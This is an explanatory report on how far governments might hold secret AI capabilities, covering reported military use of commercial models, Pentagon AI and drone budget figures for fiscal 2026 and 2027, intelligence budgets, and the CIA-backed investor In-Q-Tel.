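# Military and intelligence investment in AI, and how to judge what governments keep secret

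## What a government could be keeping secret about AI

Armed forces and intelligence agencies in many countries buy, adapt and test artificial intelligence (AI), and they keep much of that work secret. Whether a state could have AI capabilities unknown to the public, and how outsiders could tell, depends largely on what counts as a capability. An agency might be using a familiar chatbot for a secret task, which is very easy to hide, or it might have built a system better than anything a company sells, which would mean also hiding the money, computers and specialists that went into it. Evidence that settles whether an agency is hiding one of these may be worthless for judging whether it is hiding the other.

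Most of the recent argument concerns large language models, programs that take in text, and often images and computer code, and generate text in response. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Recent versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are the usual examples. The public frontier is the best capability that published models and tests show at that date. It moves within months, so a claim that a government is "ahead" means little without a date.

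A developer trains a model by using computers to adjust billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. For a frontier model, this occupies a great many specialised chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples, and it takes much less computing. It can change what information the model can provide about a subject, how it writes and which requests it refuses. A model can work with a new document without either kind of training. The user can put the document into the input, and the model uses it to answer without any change to its weights.

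### Four kinds of secret

A government might be keeping any of these from the public:

1. Undisclosed use: an agency applies a known commercial model to purposes that it does not make public.
2. An adapted model: a company or an agency retrains or reconfigures a commercial model for a government, for example on classified data.
3. Early access: a government uses or tests a company's model before the public can have it.
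4. A separate government model: a state trains a model itself, and that model exceeds the public frontier.

The best-known case of undisclosed AI use is the US raid on Caracas in January 2026, in which American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. In February the Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data company that supplies the Department of Defense. To Vima (2026) carried the article at length. An Anthropic spokesman said that the company could not comment on any specific operation, "classified or otherwise", and the department declined to comment. Both replies would have been the same had the story been false, so they are not evidence either way. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and most of the other coverage repeats it, so the many outlets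 that covered the story amount to roughly one source.

Nobody has publicly established what Claude did in the Maduro raid. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* describes possible tasks ranging from analysing PDFs to guiding autonomous drones, and adds that an Anthropic employee reportedly asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used the model. NYU Stern's *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), a university commentary, cites an Axios account in which Anthropic itself approached Palantir to raise concerns. If either account is right, Anthropic did not know what its customer was doing with the model, so a company's sincere denial would be weak evidence in a case like this. Even if the whole story is true, it concerns a model whose general abilities outsiders could test with a paid subscription, and it gives no reason to think that anyone had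 retrained Claude for the raid.

Some models adapted for military use are publicly known, although the full list of changes made to them is not. On 31 August 2026 the Department of Defense added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes both as tailored to military users. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reports that OpenAI's agreement for the platform lifted many of the usual restrictions on use but kept some safeguards.

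The Pentagon was also planning a deeper kind of adaptation, according to a US defence official cited by MIT Technology Review. The Decoder's summary of that report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, says the department would put a copy of a company's model into an accredited data centre and train it there on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would get access only rarely and with a clearance. Officials meant to try the method first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Until then, models on classified networks could process secret documents but not be trained on them. Once a model has been trained on secrets, the model itself is presumably classified, and no outsider can test it. Even so, such training is poor evidence of a secret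 lead in general ability, because a model can learn the layout of an enemy's air defences without getting any better at reasoning.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instructs agencies to design a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to "covered frontier models". These are models whose ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems passes a threshold. Agencies set the threshold through a classified testing process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models pass it. A developer that takes part can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Those partners may get the model before everyone else, and the order doesn't limit how long that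 stage lasts, so the government could well have the model more than 30 days before ordinary users do.

The order also rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. It is evidence that a channel was planned, but not that any particular model went through it. Even a confirmed case would show only that officials had early access to a model that a company had trained.

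An example of a separate government model has to be imagined. A state laboratory might train a model on its own supercomputers, find that it beats every published model, and tell only a short list of people. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, gives an idea of the resources such a laboratory could start with. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Department of Energy is to build an AI platform for scientific research that draws on the supercomputers and data of the national laboratories. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reports that the department was also to identify federal computing assets that could support the work, including cloud-based environments for training AI. These plans are all public, and owning supercomputers doesn't show that a state has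 trained a frontier model, because they are only one of the things it would need.

### What armed forces and spy agencies want AI for

Much of the demand is for office work. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil had more than 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, out of some 3 million people it is meant to serve, and that they use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration. The Pentagon told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. This is the Pentagon's account of its own product, but if it is roughly right, the gain from using software to draft documents was large.

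Intelligence agencies collect far more images, intercepted messages and reports than analysts can review, so they want software that sorts this material and connects one item with another. Palantir's Maven Smart System does this for the US military and also helps commanders follow a battle and give orders. Finding targets is similar work, since it means searching the same material for things a force might strike. The Decoder mentions models in classified settings that analysed targets in Iran. In cyber operations, a model that finds flaws in software can help an agency repair its own systems or break into someone else's. Armed forces also want drones, boats and ground vehicles that can navigate, and perhaps select targets, with little human control.

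Military tasks such as recognising a vehicle in a satellite image or steering a drone without a radio link often need only a smaller, specialised system, not a frontier model. A military may own recordings for training such systems that no company can get. A state could plausibly be ahead of everyone in one narrow task even if it is behind the public frontier in general ability. Tests of chatbots would not reveal whether it had such a lead.

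### Classification, special access programmes and classified budgets

The law reserves classified information for people who have a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning that they need the particular information for their current work. The United States has three main levels of classification, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much harm officials expect disclosure to do to national security.

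A special access programme limits who may know about it more tightly than its classification level requires. It typically keeps a list of named people who may take part, and it may have its own rooms and computer networks. The government acknowledges some of these programmes but conceals their details, and it conceals the existence of others entirely. So a senior official who says in good faith that the department has nothing better than the commercial models can speak only for the programmes he has been given access to.

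Spending leaves evidence of secret programmes, but officials can obscure that too. A classified budget is spending that the government either publishes only as a total or hides inside other budget lines. A published total can show the most a secret programme could cost, but it seldom shows what the programme does.

A document's classification mark is weak evidence about its contents. Officials classify routine material as well as important material, and declassification is slow. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a trial of AI for managing classification. According to the memo behind the trial, outdated classification and declassification procedures cause "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

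Press reports can also blur which systems are classified. Military Times reports that GenAI.mil operates at Impact Level 5, a US security standard for sensitive but unclassified data. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, says seven technology companies operate on the same platform at Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified work. Military Times is more likely to be right, because its account is more detailed and separates GenAI.mil from the combat systems that the department is developing for classified networks. Edwards probably confuses the two.

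### Why the state buys from companies

The state ordered and paid for nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft, and was the only customer. Frontier AI also began with defence money, but technology companies later took the lead in developing it. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for much of the early AI research at American universities, and in the 2000s it ran prize races for driverless cars. In 2012 a group at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on chips made for video games. Technology companies then hired many of the leading researchers. The companies had data from the web, large data centres and the product revenue to pay for more of both. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI's ChatGPT reached a mass market at the end of 2022.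 By then few universities could afford to train a frontier model.

The agencies therefore buy AI from private companies. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense signed agreements with seven companies on 1 May 2026 to put their AI systems on its classified networks. The department describes its purchasing strategy as "commercial-first". Smaller firms provide the infrastructure that lets agencies use commercial models without exposing secrets to unauthorized people (Fortune, 2026).

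The department's break with Anthropic shows most clearly how far this dependence goes. The company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department refused them and began removing Claude from its classified systems. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told reporters that about 90% of the move was done, and he praised ChatGPT and Grok as replacements. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that he also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Michael had reasons to present the change as a success, so his praise of the new models should count for less. The department's decision to turn to other companies when it was losing its main model for classified work is more informative. If it had a better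 model of its own, it could have used that instead, unless the model was too secret for this kind of work, which is a real possibility.

Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. The government system in this comparison was GenAI.mil, which at the time did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about classified networks. It does suggest that a government can buy the same frontier model the public uses and get less benefit from it.

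### The term "super intelligence"

Since 29 September 2026, US agencies have had instructions to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Researchers and companies already used "superintelligence" to mean hypothetical systems that exceed human intelligence in general. A reader who sees the official phrase in a budget or press release may easily mistake it for news of a government breakthrough.

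The US government has announced a new name for AI, "Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the executive order in full, and its third section gives the new term exactly the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. That would seem to include an email spam filter. Trump's stated reason for the change was that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

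The meaning could still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Only Congress can enact one, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. Trump has also said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, will make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal procedure and could face a free-speech challenge in court.

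Some of the new names are easy to misread. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. The name is not evidence of a spy agency's project to build a superhuman machine, although it sounds like one. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office and said that its existing programmes would continue without interruption. But the office did become less transparent. Its redesigned website names only two officials, and spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The renaming order leaves older contracts and regulations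 as they are, so anyone searching public documents has to use both the old and new terms. The order would also produce a sudden rise in "super intelligence" across federal paperwork after September 2026, even if nobody had built anything new.

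## Reading defence and intelligence budgets for AI

The 2027 budget request led to at least six different figures for US military AI and autonomy, ranging from $4.2 billion to $58.5 billion. Most were accurate, and they differed because they covered different, overlapping parts of the request. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill meant to fund most of it.

To turn a headline figure into a usable number, a reader has to find the budget line behind it, check what the line's label covers, separate what the executive requested from what the legislature provided, and remove anything counted twice. It is worth asking how much is classified only after these steps. The United States is a good case to practise on because the Department of Defense publishes most of its request line by line.

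### Fiscal 2026: "AI and autonomy" mostly meant drones

The US fiscal year 2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. For that year the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy", the first time it had given these technologies their own budget line. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) lists $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for vessels at sea, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. The request also included $1.2 billion for software and for making different systems work together, and $200 million for "AI and automation technologies".

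Aerial drones made up about 70% of the request, and vehicles of all kinds about 90%. The entry that names AI was 1.5%. The drone money pays for some AI, since a drone that navigates by itself needs software, but it also pays for airframes and engines, and the breakdown doesn't separate them.

The $200 million isn't the department's whole AI budget either. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* lists $582 million for Alpha-1, a programme that supplies data labelling and model-deployment tools to the whole department, and $486 million for Army AI research. Each is more than twice the AI entry, so both must be counted under another heading or outside the $13.4 billion. The label therefore overstates AI spending in one place and leaves it out in another, and an analyst who tracked it from year to year would mostly be tracking drone purchases.

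### Fiscal 2027: the overlapping totals

The US Department of Defense now issues its budget papers as the Department of War, a secondary name President Trump gave it in 2025. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives the broadest AI figure, $58.5 billion for AI and "Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control". The latter is the effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services, and can include ordinary networking as well as AI.

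The book itemises $57.3 billion of the total. The largest part is $46.0 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure. Another $6.8 billion would go to adding AI to existing systems and office work, $2.3 billion to Maven and a related targeting network, and $2.2 billion to research. The remaining $1.2 billion or so has no description.

The $46.0 billion is itself a sum of three entries, which appear in the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026):

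- $29.5 billion for equipment that the Office of the Secretary of Defense would buy
- $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's networking
- $4.2 billion for equipment that DISA would buy

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* uses the name "AI Arsenal" for the $29.5 billion. The Overview Book uses it for all $46.0 billion, so two writers can give different prices for the AI Arsenal and both cite an official document. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* presents the smallest entry, $4.2 billion, as the price of building the military's computing foundation, although it is 9% of the $46.0 billion.

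Searching line titles for "artificial intelligence" would find the $4.2 billion but miss the $29.5 billion, which is in a line called "Major Equipment, OSD". The same line includes $1.0 billion for a new National Security Investment Fund. DefenseScoop reports that the AI Arsenal money would also set up this fund, but the department's table lists the two amounts separately, so they are probably unrelated apart from sharing a budget line.

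The other pair of figures is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that the department set up in 2025 to succeed Replicator, a Biden-era programme for fielding thousands of cheap drones. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the department requested up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) suggests that this would be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. Other reports give $53.6 billion, which is the amount in the reconciliation request. The remaining $1.0 billion was in the ordinary request, according to the Congressional Research Service, which does analysis for Congress.

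The comparison with the previous year overstates the increase, because the department describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment and the ratio sets it against a single year's money. Jules Hurst, the official acting as the department's comptroller, also said that the armed services would run many of the programmes, so the group is partly a channel for their money.

Nor is most of it for AI. The Department of War divides the $53.6 billion into five parts:

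- $16.9 billion to buy drones for air, land and sea
- $14.4 billion for defence against other people's drones
- $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software and interfaces that let unmanned systems work together
- $4.3 billion for personnel, training and upkeep

The software is the part closest to AI research, and it accounts for about 8%.

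Official documents can mislead here too. The Overview Book gives $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems across the whole department. This is easily confused with the $53.6 billion and the $54.6 billion, but it is a different quantity. It includes $39.2 billion of the drone programme and excludes counter-drone systems, for which the Overview Book gives a further $20.6 billion. The Department of War's slides, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), instead assign the same $20.6 billion to "other autonomous and remotely operated systems" outside the drone programme. The two descriptions can hardly both be right, although the grand total is between $74 billion and $75 billion either way.

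| Reported figure | What it covers | Overlap with other figures | Amount that depends on reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control | Includes the $46.0 billion | At least $46.0 billion |
| $46.0 billion | Sovereign AI infrastructure; "AI Arsenal" in the wide sense | Inside the $58.5 billion | All |
| $29.5 billion | Data centres, chips and supercomputers; "AI Arsenal" in the narrow sense | Inside the $46.0 billion | All |
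| $4.2 billion | Equipment that DISA would buy | Inside the $46.0 billion | All |
| $54.6 billion | DAWG, full request | Includes the $53.6 billion | $53.6 billion |
| $53.6 billion | Drone programme, run through DAWG | Inside the $54.6 billion | All |
| $225.9 million | DAWG in fiscal 2026 | Earlier year | None of the 2027 package |

The six figures for fiscal 2027 add up to about $246 billion, but some of them overlap. Without the overlaps, the total is $113.1 billion, or possibly less, because some of the drone software may also be counted in the $58.5 billion. Most of this total is for drones, defences against them, buildings and computer hardware.

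### The classified part

One entry in the request is openly labelled as AI, but its details are classified. The department asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and says only that the money will "accelerate disruptive capabilities", with details available at a higher classification. The entry is in a research and development line called "Multi-Domain Joint Operations". The money is therefore probably meant for building or testing something new, but the line's name would fit a cyber weapon, a planning system or a swarm of drones about equally well.

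It isn't clear whether the $58.5 billion includes the $2.4 billion, so adding the two together would be a guess. The $2.4 billion is too large to fit in the $1.2 billion that the Overview Book leaves undescribed, so it must be either in one of the described categories or outside the total.

The entry is useful mainly as an upper limit. If the label is accurate, the work in the programme's first instalment can cost no more than $2.4 billion. The limit does not cover other secret programmes, which may have budget lines that don't mention AI or no public line at all. The drone programme also has a classified annex, and the Congressional Research Service leaves classified funding out of its tables, so even a careful independent count covers only unclassified funding.

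### What Congress had provided by December 2026

Congress decides whether to fund a budget request. Most defence money comes from yearly spending bills, which in practice need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Budget papers call this money discretionary. The administration put $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion defence request into a separate reconciliation bill, which a simple majority can pass. Budget papers call that part mandatory, though Congress does not have to provide it. All of the $46.0 billion requested for AI infrastructure was in this part.

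The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a political reason for using reconciliation, which is that it needs only a majority vote, so Democrats could not demand other spending in exchange. Hurst's reason was that the money was for one-time increases and that the department wanted more freedom over when to spend it. The department had also relied on reconciliation the year before. The *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* had counted on $113.3 billion from it, and Congress approved roughly $150 billion. Lawmakers had expected that money to last ten years, but the department used it in one, which annoyed some of the Republicans whose votes it would need again, as MeriTalk reports.

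The second attempt went badly. In June Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that another such bill was "really not an option" (MeriTalk). House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" (MeriTalk, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). The House passed a budget resolution in July to start the process (Mondaq, *Planes, Trains, And Continuing Resolutions*), but Congress had not enacted the $350 billion by the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. In early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation was probably a dead end (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*).

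The ordinary defence bill had not passed either. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains that the Senate had passed none of the twelve regular spending bills, and that the government was running on a stopgap law that kept spending largely at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December. The White House then asked for an extension to 31 March 2027. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes the exceptions it wanted, including submarines, munitions, missile defence and a new battleship, none of which would pay for AI computing.

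A stopgap is especially bad for new programmes because it continues last year's funding, which for them is zero. Defence Blog found no money in the $4.2 billion AI Arsenal line in either of the two previous years. DAWG, the drone group, did have funding to continue, but only $225.9 million a year. So a sensible estimate is that, by early December, Congress had provided nothing for the AI Arsenal and was funding DAWG at an annual rate of less than half of one percent of the request.

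DAWG's prospects were better than the AI Arsenal's. The House and Senate committees that had acted by summer all supported the $1.0 billion for DAWG in the ordinary request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a bill that would move nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation plan into regular spending, and it included another $3 billion for DAWG, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The other additions MeriTalk describes are for missile defence, munitions, space and counter-drone work, so they don't show that the AI Arsenal had found another source of money.

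Military AI spending would continue even if reconciliation failed. About $12.5 billion of the $58.5 billion is outside the infrastructure request, and most of that is probably in the ordinary budget. The department can also shift money between purposes within limits, and Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that it would make trade-offs if the package failed. He was talking about buying cheap autonomous weapons instead of traditional ones, so computing may not be the first priority.

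If reconciliation had succeeded, outsiders would have had more trouble following the money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 reconciliation law gave some of its defence money for broad purposes and lacked the usual explanatory report linking each provision to a budget line. On similar terms, the department would have had more freedom to decide after the vote what "AI infrastructure" meant, which could have hidden a lot of spending without anyone classifying it.

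The Pentagon went ahead with plans for a new drone headquarters without the money. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's separate drone efforts under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee had included permission for one in its version of the yearly defence policy bill, but by December Defense Daily described support as "tenuous". According to the memo, Hegseth can instead delegate powers he already has. A headquarters can therefore have a commander and a mission well before anyone has paid for most of the drones it is supposed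 to run.

### What the AI Arsenal would buy

The department says it currently buys graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, in separate clusters as different offices need them, which it calls inefficient and too expensive to continue. The $46.0 billion would pay for regional computing centres inside and outside the continental United States, including what the department calls a "strategic training core". It would also pay for computers beside the main military headquarters and smaller systems in containers for use in the field.

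The Department of War would spend the $29.5 billion on the most expensive part, building several data centres at the same time and installing the first GPUs and supercomputers in them, according to the budget justification that DefenseScoop quotes. The buildings would meet the standard for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a space secured for handling closely held intelligence. Officials describe the infrastructure as government-owned, but the department also sets aside some of the $46.0 billion for "contractor owned contractor operated" facilities and does not say how much.

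Who owns the computers matters most when judging whether a government could have a separate model of its own. If an agency rented computers to train one, the cloud company's staff would notice thousands of chips working for weeks for one customer, even if they couldn't see the data. The agency could train the model with fewer outside witnesses on its own machines in a secured building. Chip suppliers, builders and electricity companies would still know the site existed, but would have little idea what was running on it.

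The same machines would be just as useful for running a company's model on secret documents or fine-tuning it on them. The department has announced plans to do both, but none to train a frontier model from scratch. The term "training core" could refer to fine-tuning or to training from scratch. The models such a site could train depend on the number and type of its chips, which the public descriptions leave out. The AI Arsenal is better read as making a secret model easier to attempt later than as a sign that anyone has attempted one.

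The request is also modest evidence that the department does not already have a large secret training site. If it did, it would have less reason to ask for one in public or to describe its computing as scattered clusters. But officials who want $46 billion have an incentive to make the department's existing computing sound poor, and they may not know about computers that belong to a special access programme or an intelligence agency.

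### Intelligence budgets: a total and little else

The United States divides its intelligence spending into two programmes. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA, much of the NSA and other work that serves the government as a whole. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. For fiscal 2024 Congress provided $76.5 billion for the national programme and $29.8 billion for the military one. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $81.9 billion and $33.6 billion.

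A 2007 law implementing recommendations of the 9/11 Commission requires the director of national intelligence to publish the total budget for the national intelligence programme within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. The president can waive this requirement by telling the intelligence committees that publication would damage national security. The law doesn't require a breakdown. The Department of Defense has released the total for the military intelligence programme since 2010.

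The share spent on AI can't be worked out from these numbers. The national total rose by $4.8 billion between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024, but the published figure would be the same whether the agencies spent the increase on satellites, salaries, data centres or a mix of them. Applying the AI percentage from the defence budget would be misleading, because that percentage depends heavily on drones. The total sets an upper limit on the cost of a secret AI programme, but the limit is too high to rule out much.

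Adding the intelligence totals to the defence budget would also count much of the national intelligence money twice, because the Department of Defense's published totals already include it, often under uninformative titles.

The intelligence budgets that allies publish also don't show how much goes to AI. Britain publishes combined accounts for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, its domestic, foreign and signals intelligence agencies, so outsiders can't tell which agency is behind a rise in the total. Australia publishes a separate budget for its signals agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, and in 2022 it announced A$9.9 billion over ten years for a programme called REDSPICE to expand the agency. The government named AI as one of the purposes, together with cyber operations and a large increase in staff, but outsiders can't tell how much of the money was for AI.

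## Following intelligence agencies' venture investments

Intelligence agencies rarely announce what they buy, but the American ones fund a venture firm that names many of the companies it backs. The CIA set up the firm, a non-profit called In-Q-Tel, in 1999 to find useful technology in young companies, and it files a public tax return every year. Its deals are some of the best public clues to what spy agencies want from AI, but they are much weaker evidence of what the agencies already have.

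### Why the CIA wanted an investment firm

During the Cold War, the CIA sponsored its own breakthroughs, such as the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites. By the 1990s, the money and talent in information technology had moved to commercial companies, and the agency felt left behind. Rick Yannuzzi, who helped create the firm, writes in the CIA's *In-Q-Tel* (2000) that many people in Silicon Valley knew little about the agency's needs, and that small companies often refused government contracts because complying with the procurement rules cost too much.

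The CIA created In-Q-Tel, a corporation that could deal with start-ups on their own terms. In-Q-Tel has its own board and is a charity under US tax law, not a government agency. According to its latest tax filing, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *In Q Tel Inc*, a charter agreement and annual contracts bind it to the CIA. The CIA wrote the original charter outside the normal procurement rules, and In-Q-Tel did not need the agency's approval for individual deals.

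Taxpayers provide most of the money. The table uses the filings collected by ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc* and, for 2025, Civic Intelligence.

| Year to 31 March | Revenue | Grants and contributions | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $324.4 million | $115.9 million | $107.1 million |
| 2022 | $166.2 million | $98.8 million | $116.4 million |
| 2023 | $184.1 million | $124.3 million | $117.5 million |
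| 2024 | $108.3 million | $103.3 million | $141.6 million |
| 2025 | $132.1 million | $114.2 million | $134.1 million |

The grants are fairly steady, but revenue varies widely, probably because In-Q-Tel counts gains and losses on its stakes in companies as "program services". That entry was $202 million in 2021 and minus $9.2 million in 2024, a swing that would be odd for fees but normal for investments. Palantir went public during the 2021 tax year, which probably explains much of that year's jump.

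Revenue rose by 22% from 2024 to 2025, to $132.1 million. Civic Intelligence shows a 28% fall because its table skips the 2024 filing and compares 2025 with 2023.

In-Q-Tel's founders hoped it would come to rely less on the CIA's money. About 25 years later, government grants still made up 86% of its income.

### From an agency's need to a product in use

The process starts at the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, an office inside the CIA. Its staff collect problems from the agency's divisions and write them up as a "problem set" that In-Q-Tel can take to outsiders. The first problem set covered information security, private use of the internet, links between old and new computer systems, and ways to combine maps, images and other data.

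Most start-ups have no staff with security clearances, so In-Q-Tel has to describe a problem without revealing the secret behind it. Gilman Louie, its first chief executive, discusses how it did this in Stanford's *How The CIA Began Investing In Silicon Valley*. AFCEA, an association for people who work in military and intelligence communications, reported that the CIA's internal experts, rather than In-Q-Tel, handled the needs most specific to the agency, especially in covert work. In-Q-Tel's deals therefore reflect only the CIA needs that overlap with a commercial market.

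In-Q-Tel then looks for companies that might help. It examines about 1,000 a year, according to *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025). Its own technologists can spend months questioning a promising one.

In-Q-Tel can buy shares in a company without any other agreement, which it says usually involves $250,000 to $500,000. It can also offer a technology development agreement, or work programme, which usually involves $500,000 to $3 million. George Hoyem, its head of investments, gave higher figures in 2020, putting typical deals at $1 million to $4 million, according to Sherwood News' *These are the AI companies that the CIA is investing in*.

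A work programme pays a company to adapt its product. Suppose a start-up sells online software that summarises English-language news, and an agency needs it to handle Russian and run on a network with no outside connection. In-Q-Tel would pay the start-up's engineers to make those changes and would get a licence for government use. Under the original charter, the company could keep ownership of what it invented, and the government got a permanent licence to use it for its own purposes. Because the company could then sell the improved version to other customers, a work programme is a poor way to get a capability that nobody else has.

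The tax filings show some of these payments. Among the five best-paid contractors in the year to March 2025, four did "technology development":

- Workera, which makes software for assessing employees' skills, received $1.34 million.
- Astranis, a satellite maker, received $1.0 million.
- NextSilicon, an Israeli chip designer, received about $875,000.
- pureLiFi, a Scottish company that transmits data by light, received about $875,000.

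In-Q-Tel paid 197 contractors more than $100,000 each that year, but the form requires it to name only the five highest-paid. Some of the others were presumably lawyers and consultants.

If development goes well, the Interface Center brings the product into the agency for a pilot, and an office that likes it can buy it under a separate contract. This was originally the hardest step. Washington Technology's *CIA Incubator Technologies Ready for Active Duty* (2001) reports that new hardware or software for a classified environment had to pass six boards and 136 process steps. Senior officials supported In-Q-Tel, but lower-level staff were reluctant to use technology they had not developed themselves. The CIA may well have shortened the procedure since then, but a product can still fail at any of several steps after the investment.

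### What the money can buy

In-Q-Tel usually provides a small part of a company's funding. Smith (2014), in *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA*, put the ratio at $11 of venture capital for every In-Q-Tel dollar, which would make its share about one dollar in twelve. In 2017 Charlie Greenbacker, who led In-Q-Tel's technical work on AI, estimated the share at about one in fifteen (Tucker, 2017). By 2025 the firm's own figure was about $40 from commercial investors for each of its dollars, or one in forty-one. These estimates may not count the same things, but they suggest that In-Q-Tel's share has been falling.

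In-Q-Tel can influence a company even when it owns only a small share. It normally gets a board observer, who can attend directors' meetings but not vote. The work programme gives it a say in particular features, and it can introduce the company to a customer that would otherwise be very hard to reach. Greenbacker described the aim as putting "a little bit of pressure at the right spot". He also said that AI start-ups needed the intelligence agencies' money less than other young companies did, because so many other investors wanted to fund them. In-Q-Tel therefore probably has less leverage in AI than in most of the fields it invests in.

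In-Q-Tel could pay for only a small part of the AI industry. Its total income in the year to 31 March 2025 was $132.1 million. On the last day of that year, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, about 300 times as much. If In-Q-Tel had sold all its publicly traded securities and emptied its cash accounts, it would have raised about $394 million, or 1% of the round.

OpenAI's round also had to cover staff, failed experiments and the computers that serve customers, so it doesn't show what one model costs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of training GPT-4, released in 2023, at more than $100 million. In-Q-Tel's yearly income is in that range, but about half of its spending goes on pay and benefits, and GPT-4 was well behind the frontier by 2025. It also has no team that trains such models. Its money can get an agency an early look at a company and a few changes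 to a product, but not a frontier model.

None of this limits what the agencies could pay for. In-Q-Tel's grants for the year to March 2024 were just over 0.1% of the National Intelligence Program's budget for fiscal 2024. An agency that wanted to train a secret model would have far more money elsewhere and no reason to involve a fund that files public tax returns. The agencies can also get frontier models through direct contracts with AI laboratories.

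### Fewer, larger bets

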